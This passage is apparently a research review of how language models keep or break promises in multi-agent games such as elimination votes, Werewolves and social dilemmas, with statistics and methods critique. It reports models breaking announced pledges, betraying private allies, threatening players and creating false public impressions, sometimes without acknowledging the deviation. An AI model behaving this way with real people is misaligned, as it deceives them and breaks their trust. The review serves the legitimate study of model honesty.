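The three Qwen3 models improve more gradually with size. From smallest to largest, they followed 82%, 87% and 88% of their calls and spared 83%, 85% and 91% of their allies. GPT-4o followed slightly more of its calls than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It spared a smaller share of its allies, but the counts are small, with four broken declarations for GPT-4o and two for GPT-4o-mini.

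Size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B are about the same size, but Qwen3-4B followed 87% of its calls and Gemma3-4B only 59%. Qwen2.5-3B, from an older generation than the other Qwen models, followed 62%, much less than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

GPT-5-mini is hard to compare with the other models. He and colleagues ran it at its default reasoning effort, which lets it work through the position before it replies. They switched this reasoning off in the Qwen3 models, and the GPT-4o and Gemma 3 models do not have it. GPT-5-mini's lead could therefore come from reasoning, newer training or greater general ability.

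The ten models are mostly small or older, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so extending the trend to those would be risky. A more capable model should lose track of its promises less often, but it may also be better at identifying when breaking one would give it an advantage.

### How models break their calls

Weak and strong models break their word in different ways, He and colleagues found. Weak models call for one player's removal and then vote for someone nobody had named. Strong models switch to a target another player has proposed once their own call has lost support.

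Switching like this is often sensible. Suppose P1 calls for a vote against P4, but everyone who speaks afterwards wants to remove P5. In Dead Last, removing a player takes more than half of the votes, so P1 would waste its vote by sticking with P4. If P1 votes against P5 instead, that counts as a broken call, but few players would consider it a betrayal.

The kept rate therefore also partly measures influence, because a model that persuades others to vote with it rarely needs to switch. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive of the ten. After it first called for a player's removal, 74% of the other players' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time. Its 92% kept rate may be partly due to other players following it.

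A vote for a player nobody had named looks more like a mistake. Results from Werewolves, another game He and colleagues ran, make this more plausible. The two werewolves know each other and win as a team, so a werewolf usually has little reason to vote against its partner. GPT-5-mini never did so in 58 votes, but Gemma3-4B did so in 23% of its votes and Qwen3-1.7B in 36%. Human players sometimes sacrifice a partner to look innocent, but that tactic seems unlikely to explain these results, because the smallest model would have to be using it most often.

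The two measures do not match perfectly, since Qwen3-1.7B followed 82% of its own calls in the elimination games. Still, a model that often votes against a partner whose wins and losses it shares will probably also vote against some declared allies for no good reason.

An earlier version of the study, *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), offers a possible explanation for Qwen2.5-3B's low rate. The model often paraphrased the previous speaker instead of making its own argument. If it also copied its calls, they may have had little connection to its votes.

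Models that followed more of their calls tended to have higher ratings in the two elimination games, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 across the ten models. This is only suggestive, because there are so few models and most of their ratings are close together. Luck also matters a lot in these games. When He and colleagues played the same *Survivor* deals twice, both times with discussion, the winner changed in 73% of the deals.

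### Following one's own call and following someone else's

A call affects everyone who hears it. Other players cast 65% of their votes for the named player. This is a more demanding baseline than random voting because it shows how often players at the same table vote for that player without having made that call.

The speakers' overall kept rate of 83% gives a corrected rate of 0.77 against the random baseline of 25%. Using the listeners' 65% as the baseline instead lowers the corrected rate to (0.83 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.51, and lowers GPT-5-mini's from 0.89 to 0.77. Speakers are still more likely than listeners to follow a call, but much of their consistency may come from players agreeing on a target.

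The listeners are an imperfect comparison group because some of them had made the same call, and a speaker may choose a target that is already unpopular. A better comparison would use only players who had not yet committed to a target.

He and colleagues replayed games without discussion, and the results also show how strongly discussion affects votes. In *Survivor*, players then had no voting calls to follow, and their votes were almost as scattered as random ones.

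Discussion made an even bigger difference in Dead Last. The last three players share the points only if they all propose the same split, which they did in 40% of finals with discussion and 2% without it. When players still disagreed after discussion, some may have held out for a larger share, and others may have failed to coordinate even though agreement would have benefited all three.

### The buddy betrayal rate

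lechmazur's Elimination Game has the private messages that He and colleagues' games lack. Eight models play. In each round, every player makes one public statement of up to 80 words and ranks the others as chat partners. The players then hold three private exchanges, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words per message, before they vote in secret. The leaderboard from early 2025 covers 24 models, including GPT-4.5 Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in roughly 1,200 games. Each game has six elimination rounds and 33 ballots before any revotes, which makes about 40,000 ballots in total.

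Of lechmazur's charts, the buddy betrayal rate comes closest to measuring broken promises. It shows how often a model votes against a private chat partner. A second chart shows how often each model is the victim of such a vote. Neither chart accounts for what the two players said to each other, so the betrayal rate can be higher or lower than the rate of broken promises, as these invented cases show.

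| P1's private message to P2 | P1's vote | Buddy betrayal? | Pledge kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're safe from me tonight." | P2 | Yes | No |
| "I'm voting for you tonight." | P2 | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm voting for P5 tonight." | P4, not a chat partner | No | No |
| "Who worries you most?" | P2 | Yes | No pledge |

The second case is plausible. In one log line that lechmazur quotes, Gemini 2.0 Flash tells P6, "Damage control won't work. I'm voting you." If it wrote this in a private chat and then voted for P6, the rate would include that vote as a betrayal even though the model did what it had announced. In another line, the same model tells P8, "Vote P6 or I vote you", which is a conditional pledge to vote against P8.

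The rate also needs its own chance baseline. With *n* players left, a random voter that has talked to *k* of the others votes against one of them with probability *k*/(*n* − 1). With one partner, this is 14% in the first round, when eight players remain, and 50% when three remain. With three different partners, it is 43% in the first round. When three players remain, a player that has talked to both opponents must vote against a chat partner.

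Successful models play more of these late rounds, so they would tend to have higher betrayal rates even if every model voted at random. Partner choice probably has the opposite effect, because players rank the others before the software pairs them and presumably prefer those they trust. A fair ranking would compare each model's betrayal rate with the chance rate for the rounds and partners it had.

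The victim chart has a similar problem. A model that many players want to talk to has more chat partners who might later vote against it, so a high victim rate could reflect popularity as well as gullibility.

### What the voters gave as reasons

Players give a short reason with each vote, and lechmazur summarises the reasons for votes against chat partners. MiniMax-Text-01 described the partners it voted against as gaining influence, plotting against it or too unpredictable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited alliances that could dominate the game.

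Some of the quoted reasons show a model voting against a player because of their alliance. Llama 3.3 70B said it voted against P2 in one game because its private conversations with P2 "suggested a strong alliance", so removing P2 might help it later. In another game, it voted against P4 because P4 had learned too much about its strategy. These reasons show that some of the votes went against real allies, which can't be established from the rate alone. However, lechmazur gives only examples and summaries, and doesn't count how often each reason came up.

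Players voted against Amazon Nova Pro and Llama 3.3 70B in the first round partly because these models had started forming alliances so early, which made them seem manipulative or dangerous. A model that leaves in the first round has cast only one ballot, so if offering alliances early attracts votes, the data will contain fewer ballots from some of the models most eager to make promises.

The logs could provide a proper rate of kept promises. *A Game of Bots*, a blog post about the tournament, includes a one-line command that randomly samples their messages. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeps an alliance secret while giving a false impression in public to steer another player's vote. A language model picked the scariest lines from such samples for the post, so the example does not show how often this happens. SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, a listing of the project, shows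 that lechmazur was still updating the project ten months after creating it and that buddy betrayal was still one of its measures.

### The version without private messages

lechmazur has also run a version of the Elimination Game with public statements only, and ranked the models by skill in it. This version has no chat partners, so it can't have a buddy betrayal rate. A comparison of the two rankings can show which models rely on private talk to win, but a model could drop several places without private messages whether it had used them to build honest alliances or to deceive people.

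For studying promises, the messages and ballots behind the two rankings would be more useful than the rankings themselves. A researcher could label the pledges in both versions, match them to the next ballots, and compare how often each model kept its pledges with the rates expected by chance. Because the two versions share many conditions, this would give a much better idea of whether models break private promises more often than public ones.

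## Does a model that keeps its word in one game keep it in others?

GPT-5-mini kept its word more often than any other model in the elimination games that He and colleagues ran. But in a set of one-shot games without voting, it broke two-thirds of its announcements, the same share as a player that ignored them. Other models' rankings also vary between experiments, and no developer's models are the most faithful in all of them.

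Nearly all of this evidence concerns moves and contributions rather than ballots. It can help show whether promise-keeping is a general trait, but not how often models keep their voting pledges.

### Nine models in six one-shot games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models in six games where each model publicly announced an action and then privately chose one. In three of the games, the model promises one of two moves. Players in the Diner's Dilemma order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone must give up a small gain or everyone takes a large loss, and in El Farol Bar, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half of the players go. In the other three, the model promises a number from 0 to 5. Players choose how many fish to catch from a lake that collapses if they take too many (Tragedy of the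 Commons), how many tokens to put into a shared pool (Public Goods), or how hard to work on a project whose reward depends on the player who works least (Weakest Link).

Each model played alone. It received the rules, the action it had supposedly announced and a summary of the other players' announcements, then had to choose its actual action and briefly explain why. There was only one round, so nobody could punish a broken promise. Shi and colleagues tested each model on 756 scenarios, covering groups of three, four and five players, and took the most common of five answers to each. The models deviated from their announcements 56.6% of the time, with each model, game and group size weighted equally.

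The researchers sorted the deviations by their effect on the player and the group, assuming that everyone else acted as announced. A win-win deviation raises the player's payoff without harming the group, while a selfish one raises it at the group's expense. An altruistic deviation helps the group without raising the player's payoff, and a sabotaging one helps neither.

For example, suppose a model has announced a catch of 2 fish and its two companions have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total of 10 exceeds the lake's limit of 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the model catches 1 fish instead, it saves the lake and still has a fish, which is a win-win deviation. Catching none would be an altruistic deviation.

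When a given type of deviation was available, the models made it 72.9% of the time if it was win-win, 38.4% if selfish, 27.7% if altruistic and 19.3% if sabotaging. The game determines which types are possible. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable deviation harms the group, so a model can't make a win-win deviation.

| Model | Deviated | Chance-corrected kept rate | Game with fewest deviations | Game with most deviations |
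|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0.56 | Public Goods, 0% | El Farol, 85% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 0.19 | Public Goods, 29% | Commons, 67% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 0.17 | Volunteer's, 24% | Commons, 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 0.15 | Diner's, 37% | El Farol, 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 0.15 | Volunteer's, 7% | El Farol, 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 0.12 | Public Goods, 37% | Commons, 76% |
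| GPT-5 | 64% | 0.04 | Volunteer's, 37% | Public Goods and Weakest Link, 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.00 | All two-option games, 50% | All six-option games, 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | −0.02 | Volunteer's, 50% | Weakest Link, 83% |

The corrected rates use the same formula as those for voting pledges. Each possible announcement came up equally often, so a player that ignored its announcements would break half of them in the two-option games and five-sixths in the six-option games, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its announcements at all three group sizes. It probably worked out the most profitable action each time and kept its word only when the announcement matched that action. On the corrected scale, eight of the nine models gave their announcements little or no weight.

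Deviation rates across the nine models also varied widely between games, from 38% in the Volunteer's Dilemma to 68% in the Tragedy of the Commons, but much of that difference arises because the Tragedy of the Commons offers more options. The result for El Farol Bar is more surprising, because the models deviated 67% of the time, while ignoring their announcements would have produced a rate of 50%. In the three-player version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in all six scenarios. It gained in three and lost in three, so neither dishonesty nor good calculation explains its choices.

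Qwen3-30B seems much more faithful to its announcements than the other models, but only in some games. In Weakest Link, it passed up more than 90% of the win-win deviations open to it, which may reflect weak arithmetic as much as honesty. Weak arithmetic is a less likely explanation in Public Goods, where contributing nothing is always the most profitable choice. Qwen3-30B contributed what it had announced in every scenario, while the larger Qwen3-235B contributed nothing, regardless of what it had announced. In El Farol Bar, both models broke more than 80% of their announcements.

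### Did the models notice that they were breaking a promise?

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the deviating model never mentioned its announcement in its reasoning, and a 2 means that it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging the deviation. A 3 means that it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". A 4 means that it used a word like "lie" or "betray", and a 5 means that it reasoned strategically, for instance by considering that nobody could see its choice.

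Half of the deviations scored 1, 4% scored 2, 30% scored 3, and 16% scored 4 or 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without showing in their reasoning that they know it. This conclusion depends on whether a score of 3, a neutral acknowledgement, counts as awareness. If it does, most deviations showed awareness in five of the nine models; otherwise, most deviations lacked it in all nine.

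Awareness was only weakly related to how often a model deviated. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-235B had nearly the same deviation rate, but 89% of GPT-5-nano's deviations scored 1 or 2 for awareness, compared with 21% of Qwen3-235B's.

Some of this difference may come from the texts the judge could read. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model can leave out a consideration that affected its choice. OpenAI also filters its models' reasoning before releasing it, and its GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest awareness scores.

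A few deviations may not have been deliberate. In one printed example, Qwen3-30B announced a catch of 0 fish, then argued that it should honour its commitment and concluded that 0 was optimal, but its recorded catch was 5.

### Announcements that the model did not write

A model may drop an assigned announcement more easily than a real promise. The prompt includes an announcement attributed to the model, but the model never argued for that action or told anyone to rely on it. A sensible player would also not make many of the assigned announcements, such as a plan to take a catch that is bound to empty the lake. A model might reasonably treat such a line as background information.

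Shi and colleagues assigned the promises that models announced, so that every model would face the same choices. They expect that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably also break promises it chose itself. This doesn't follow if assigned promises are easier to break, but the group's next experiment gives the prediction some support.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents play the same six games for ten rounds and write their own announcements. They again promise moves and numbers, not ballots. The first round compares best with the one-shot games because the players have no history yet. The table shows the share of announcements each family's model broke, first when the experimenters assigned them and then when the model wrote them and played with copies of itself.

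| Game | Claude: assigned / own | GPT: assigned / own | Llama: assigned / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 37% / 100% | 50% / 90% | 63% / 96% |
| El Farol Bar | 97% / 39% | 50% / 46% | 60% / 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53% / 60% | 37% / 10% | 63% / 98% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 56% / 95% | 80% / 86% | 76% / 31% |
| Public Goods | 46% / 100% | 83% / 97% | 37% / 89% |
| Weakest Link | 50% / 0% | 83% / 57% | 54% / 72% |
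| Average | 57% / 66% | 64% / 64% | 59% / 81% |

The models compared are different versions (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Maverick). Even so, the newer models on average broke their own announcements at least as often as the older ones broke announcements assigned to them.

One reason is that a model writing its own announcement can choose what the others would like to hear. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma, but half of its assigned announcements were for that dish, so it could break only the other half. A model that always promises the cheap dish and always orders the expensive one breaks every promise. The prompt in *When Agents Lie* may also have encouraged broken promises, because it had each model plan privately what it would do and, separately, what it would say.

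Models wrote their own statements in both games, so authorship can't explain why they mostly kept their word in elimination games. The incentives differ. A player that calls for votes against P4 usually wants P4 removed, whereas a diner who promises to order the cheap dish always earns more by breaking the promise.

### Low cooperation is not the same as a large say–do gap

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, models write their own promises about how many tokens they will contribute to a shared pool. Each of five agents receives 20 tokens per round and privately decides how many to put in. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.32 of each token it puts in. The researchers flagged a promise as broken if the amount an agent gave differed from the amount it had announced in a public message by more than 5 tokens or by more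 than 25% of the announced amount.

Qwen Plus made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, or about 19 (Wilson interval 9% to 20%). Grok 3 broke 0.9% of its promises. When they played without messages or a manager, Qwen never contributed and Grok contributed something only 16% of the time. The paper therefore calls Grok an honest defector and Qwen a liar.

The contrast between Grok's 16% contribution rate and its low rate of broken promises is weaker than it seems, because the 16% comes from a condition in which agents could not make promises. Once agents could send public messages, Grok contributed 95% of the time, so its low rate of broken promises comes largely from conditions in which it cooperated. Qwen is easier to interpret, because with public messages it contributed 55.5% of the time and had a deception rate of 33.5%.

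The Diner's Dilemma in *When Agents Lie* better separates cooperation from the say–do gap. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, both ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap one, but within a few rounds they were announcing the expensive one. From then on they had no say–do gap, though they never cooperated. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated almost perfectly while breaking 98% of their announcements.

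In voting, too, cooperating is different from keeping promises. A player that refuses every alliance and openly names its targets may be hard to work with, but it hasn't broken any pledges. Studies that report only how often a model cooperates can't show whether it keeps its word.

The contribution game also includes some private promises about votes, although these votes elect a manager instead of eliminating a player. Candidates privately offered rewards for support. Of the deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward, both sides fulfilled only 18%, voters broke 39%, and managers broke 33%. These figures are much worse than those for public promises, but the paper does not give the number of deals or say whether a voter had to accept an offer before it counted. If unanswered offers are included, many of the "broken" deals were never pledges by the voter.

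### Does any family keep its word more reliably?

Few models appear in more than one of these studies, and those that do not rank consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated from 57% of its assigned announcements, but in the contribution game its deception rate was between 0% and 2% under three rules about who could see punishments. Qwen3-30B was the most faithful of the nine models in the one-shot games, while Qwen Plus, a different model from the same developer, was the least faithful of the six in the contribution game.

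In the table of assigned and self-written announcements, the three families rank in the same order for both kinds, from fewest to most broken, only in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Three families can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would produce about one match in six games.

The models' choices in the Diner's Dilemma were more stable than their honesty. With assigned announcements, Llama-3.3-70B ordered the cheap dish in 21 of 24 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered the expensive one in 21, and GPT-5 ordered the expensive one in all 24. The newer models had the same preferences when they wrote their own announcements. A model family may therefore play a particular game in a habitual way, so that its kept rate depends on how often the announcements conflict with that habit.

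Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, makes a stronger case for lasting traits. Three models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises, choosing a public signal and a private action separately each turn. Payne argues that their strategic "personalities" closely resembled those of earlier models from the same companies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But results also changed dramatically with the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. These figures measure winning rather than promise-keeping, but they show that a model's record under one set of rules can be a misleading guide to how it will do under another.

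Differences between versions make it hard to generalize about model families. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The experiment measured cooperation, not promise-keeping, but it suggests that GPT-4o's good record in the contribution game may not predict how newer OpenAI models behave. Results for Qwen models also vary. One cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), while Qwen Plus contributed nothing in the no-message version of the contribution game.

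Prompts also affect whether a model cooperates. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave small open models different characters to play. Characters built around trust or duty cooperated most consistently, and analytical ones were more likely to exploit their partner. A model can also misread the options. In one exchange from *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although Option A meant defection. A promise based on that misunderstanding would look broken, or look kept for the wrong reason.

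How often a model keeps its word can depend on its opponents, even when the rules stay the same. In Weakest Link, Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced when it played with copies of itself. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it had a deception rate of 60% when it spoke first and 13% when it spoke last. The order probably matters because effort above the group's minimum is wasted. The first speaker has to announce a number before it knows what the others will do, and may then have good reason to choose a lower one. *When Agents Lie* also found that the same model can be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another.

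In the contribution game, when agents could no longer tell who had punished them, GPT-4o's deception rate rose from 0% to 2.4% and Grok's from 0% to 4.3%, while Qwen's stayed at about 21% and DeepSeek's at 0%. These results fit the idea that some models have a stable disposition within one game, but the researchers ran only five trials per condition and gave no estimates of uncertainty. In two runs of what appears to be the same condition, without messages or a manager, DeepSeek's cooperation was 64% and 97%, and Gemini's was 96% and 55.5%. If repeating a condition can move cooperation by 30 or 40 points, changes of 2 to 4 points in deception rates are weak evidence for any trait.

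## At what stage of a game do pledges break?

Game theory suggests that players should break more pledges near the end of a game, when fewer rounds remain to punish them. No study found so far reports how often language models keep their pledges in each round of an elimination game, whether they made them in private messages or in open discussion. The closest data come from repeated games without voting, where models mostly went back on their announcements less often as play went on.

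### Why the end of a game is different

In the first round of a seven-player game, a new ally could be useful for four more rounds, and a player known for betrayal would have to get through those rounds without partners. Both reasons for keeping a pledge weaken as fewer rounds remain.

Backward induction gives a stronger prediction by starting from the last round and working back. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short proof for a game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help someone else. In the last round, helping can't bring anything in return, so a self-interested player refuses. In the round before, players know that nobody will help in the last round whatever they do now, so they refuse again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

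This argument requires players to know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The paper's first version compared this with the backward-induction prediction, but the second withdrew the comparison because the models could not know when the game would end.

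In an elimination game, players can usually work out how many rounds remain by counting who is left. But the argument fits voting only loosely, because refusing to help always saves money, while voting against an ally helps a player only if the ally is a bigger obstacle than the other candidates. A self-interested player would therefore give its promises no weight but would still keep those that happened to suit it.

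A jury works against late betrayal because it adds another step after the last elimination. A player betrayed in the three-player round, who could otherwise do nothing about it, soon joins the players eliminated earlier in choosing the winner.

Jurors might not carry out this threat, though, because they have nothing left to win. A juror that cared only about its own result would be indifferent between the finalists, so it would need some other preference, such as resentment, to punish a traitor. Language models seem to bring other preferences to the jury. Murphy found that jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company than jurors from other companies were, although the rules gave them no reason to. That analysis did not test whether jurors also resent broken promises.

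### A pact with three players left

Suppose A, B and C remain, and A and B have promised to take each other to the final two. A expects to win the jury vote with probability 0.4 against B and 0.7 against C. If A keeps the pact and C leaves, A wins with probability 0.4. If A breaks it and B leaves, A's chance is 0.7 minus whatever B's resentment costs. Calling that cost *r*, breaking the pact pays if

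0.7 − *r* > 0.4, or *r* < 0.3

This assumes that A cares only about winning, that its estimates are right, that B keeps its side of the pact by voting against C, and that C votes against B. The last assumption matters because A can't remove B alone. If C votes against A instead, all three players have one vote each, and in Agent Island the software then removes one of them at random. If *q* is the probability that C votes against B, breaking the pact pays only if

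*r* < (*q* − 0.1) / (1 + 2*q*)

The limit is still 0.3 when A is certain of C's vote, but it falls to 0.2 when C is equally likely to vote either way. When *q* is below 0.1, A should keep the pact even if B would bear no grudge.

One resentful juror may not lower A's chance of winning enough to stop A from breaking the pact. Agent Island has five jurors, so a finalist needs three votes. If each juror independently preferred A to C with probability 0.61, A would win about 70% of the time. If B were certain to vote against A, A would need three of the other four votes and would win 49% of the time. That is a drop of 21 percentage points, so A should still break the pact if it is sure of C's vote. If the betrayal also turned a second juror against A, A would need all three remaining votes. Its chance of winning would then be 23%, a drop of 47 points from the original 70%, and A should keep its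 word.

Much therefore depends on whether jurors care about betrayals of other players. Each finalist has a reason to tell jurors about the other's betrayals. In one log line that lechmazur quotes, DeepSeek R1 accuses a rival of choosing "opportunism over loyalty" and breaking alliances when convenient.

Other quoted lines show models reasoning much as A does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests targeting P7, warning that the eliminated players might favour P7 if the two reached the end together. DeepSeek R1 urges its allies to remove P2 immediately because P2 would appeal more to the jury. Models therefore sometimes think ahead to the jury, but these quotes don't show how often they do.

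Murphy's sample game is no better as a test. XTFR voted out ZJLW, its first-round partner, when three players were left, then lost the jury vote to PXBB. But PXBB had also voted against ZJLW, so the jury could not choose a finalist that had spared ZJLW.

### Round-by-round data from other games

The closest data on broken promises come from Shi and colleagues' ten-round games, in which models announced a move and then chose one privately. The table shows how often models did not play the move they had announced when they played with copies of themselves.

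| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in round 2, then 12–28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% by round 10 |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% in round 9 |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% by round 10 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% by round 5 |

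Among the 18 combinations of model and game, only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma broke more announcements as the game went on, and the increase came in the first half. Shi and colleagues report no jump at the end of the game.

The falling rate is weak evidence against late betrayal in elimination games. The prompt templates do not mention the number of rounds, so the models could not prepare for the last one unless the rules inserted into the templates gave the number. Nobody left the game, and there was no jury. The rate may also have fallen because models stopped announcing moves they did not intend to make, rather than because they became more cooperative.

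When models know which round is last, some change their behaviour abruptly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. The models made moves but no promises. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 56.9% of the time in round 10. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

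Affonso interprets Claude's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but the experiment can't establish this. The strongest models played against fixed strategies, including one that always defects, and completed only one trial of each pairing. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so its gradual decline in cooperation could come mostly from uncooperative opponents. Gemini's sudden drop is much harder to explain without the approaching end of the game.

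Smaller models may not look ahead in this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. The largest instruction-tuned model cooperated more in games that could continue after any round than in games with a fixed end, but no model worked backwards from the last round. The open models in He and colleagues' elimination games are in the same size range, so a collapse like Gemini's would be surprising in those models.

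A model can also mention that a game may end soon without acting on it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often models' written reasons referred to how long the game might last. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, the reasons did so in 146 of 148 cases for Gemini and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's model. One of the OpenAI model's reasons cites the 75% chance but still argues for cooperating, to build trust.

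The clearest claim of late betrayal is in lechmazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, a three-player race with public talk before each move. Players choose to advance one, three or five steps, and those who pick the same number don't move. Large models, lechmazur writes, "charm first, then knife their partners late". This is an observation about play, and lechmazur doesn't report how often betrayal happens in early and late rounds.

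A prompt can also affect when agents break their pledges. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), agents trade resources after promising what they will give. Their prompt includes a note that betrayal rates have been higher near the end of the game. If those agents break more promises late, they may be following that hint.

### Why raw kept rates change as players leave

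Even perfect round-by-round counts could be misleading, because a random vote is more likely to match a pledge as players are eliminated. A player that followed each pledge with probability 0.6 and otherwise voted at random would tend to keep a higher share of its pledges in later rounds, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

| Players left | Protection pledges: random voter | Protection pledges: this player | Target pledges: random voter | Target pledges: this player |
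|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 92% | 20% | 68% |
| 5 | 75% | 90% | 25% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 87% | 33% | 73% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

The player would seem to become less loyal if we counted only protection pledges, and more loyal if we counted only target pledges. A combined rate could rise or fall, depending on which kind of pledge was more common at each stage.

The chance-corrected rate solves this problem if researchers calculate it separately for each kind of pledge and each number of players left. It is 0.6 in every row of the table. Grouping by players left is safer than grouping by round number because a vote in Dead Last can fail to remove anyone, so the third round may still have six players.

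Corrected rates for early protection pledges are less precise, however. With six players left, the correction divides by 0.2, which multiplies random error by five, compared with only two when three players are left. For the player in the table, 100 pledges would give a margin of about ±0.27 with six players left and ±0.16 with three. It would take nearly three times as many early pledges to get the same precision as late ones.

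Some late breaks are also unavoidable, since a player who has promised to spare two allies must vote against one of them once only the three are left. In another line from lechmazur's logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tells an opponent that in an alliance of four, "Someone must be fourth". An analysis by stage should therefore count separately the ballots on which the voter had promised to spare everyone it could vote against. Otherwise these forced breaks will be mistaken for growing disloyalty.

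Pledges may become harder to check as a game nears its end. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes one ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which an agent cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. On a scale of 0 to 100, the strength of its commitments fell from 79 in the first three rounds to 55 in the next six and 22 in the last. The friendliness of its tone fell less, from 91 to 61. A labeller looking for explicit promises might have found none in the last round, and so recorded no broken promise. This was a single illustrative game, but it is a good reason to report the number of pledges per ballot at each stage as well as the share kept.

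### The players who survive

The players left at the end of a game are not a random sample of those who started. In Murphy's games, GPT-5.5 won 68 of 152, about three times what chance would give in a seven-player game. It must therefore have reached the last rounds unusually often, so its behavior will affect the figures for late rounds more than those for early ones.

Suppose half of the early pledges come from models with a corrected rate of 0.8 and half from models with a rate of 0.4, for an average of 0.6. If the less loyal models survive more often and make two-thirds of the late pledges, the average falls to 0.53, even though each model's rate stays the same.

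One solution is to estimate the effects of the model and the stage together. If *c* is the chance rate for a pledge, its expected kept rate can be written as

*c* + (1 − *c*)(*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the corrected rate of the model that made the pledge in a chosen reference round, and *b* is the change from that round to the current one. The estimate of *b* then comes from comparing each model with itself, whichever models happen to be common late in the game.

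Selection effects can remain even among copies of one model, since the copies that reach the last round may be those whose early betrayals worked or those that had reliable partners. Examining the earlier pledges of only the players who reached the last round would leave out every player whose early betrayal led to its elimination. It is better to include all the players present at each stage and compare those in similar positions, for example with the same number of allies and the same number of votes against them so far.

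### What the released logs could show

Agent Island has the best data for this question. Its 999 games should include 6,993 ballots from rounds with seven players and 2,997 from rounds with three, minus any the software failed to read. If a third of the three-player ballots came with one checkable protection pledge, and players kept 80% of those pledges, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. The real margin would be wider because pledges from the same game are related, but a collapse like the one in Gemini's cooperation would still be easy to see.

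The data that He and colleagues released could provide a similar breakdown by stage for open discussion, though their published rates combine all the stages. Both of their games stop eliminating players once three remain, so the data can show whether loyalty changes between six and four players, but not what happens in the round where A has to choose between B and C. lechmazur's games continue down to two finalists, but the published betrayal charts break the results down by model, not by stage.

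The Agent Island logs could also help estimate how much a juror's resentment reduces its support for a finalist. Among jurors whom a finalist had pledged to protect, a researcher could compare the finalist's support from those it had voted to eliminate with its support from those it had spared. Voting to eliminate someone may cause resentment even without a promise, so the researcher would need to make the same comparison among jurors who had received no pledge. The difference between the two gaps would estimate the effect of the broken promise itself. Because ballots are secret, the researcher would also have to check whether each juror knew, or at least believed, that the finalist had voted against it.

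## Is a broken pledge a planned lie?

A broken pledge is a planned lie only if the player already intended a different vote when it made the pledge. The ballot can't show this because it comes later. So if P1 promises to spare P2 and then votes to eliminate P2, a researcher needs some record of what P1 intended when it made the promise.

Strategic deception takes more evidence still. P1 must also have wanted P2 to believe the pledge, and expected to gain from that belief.

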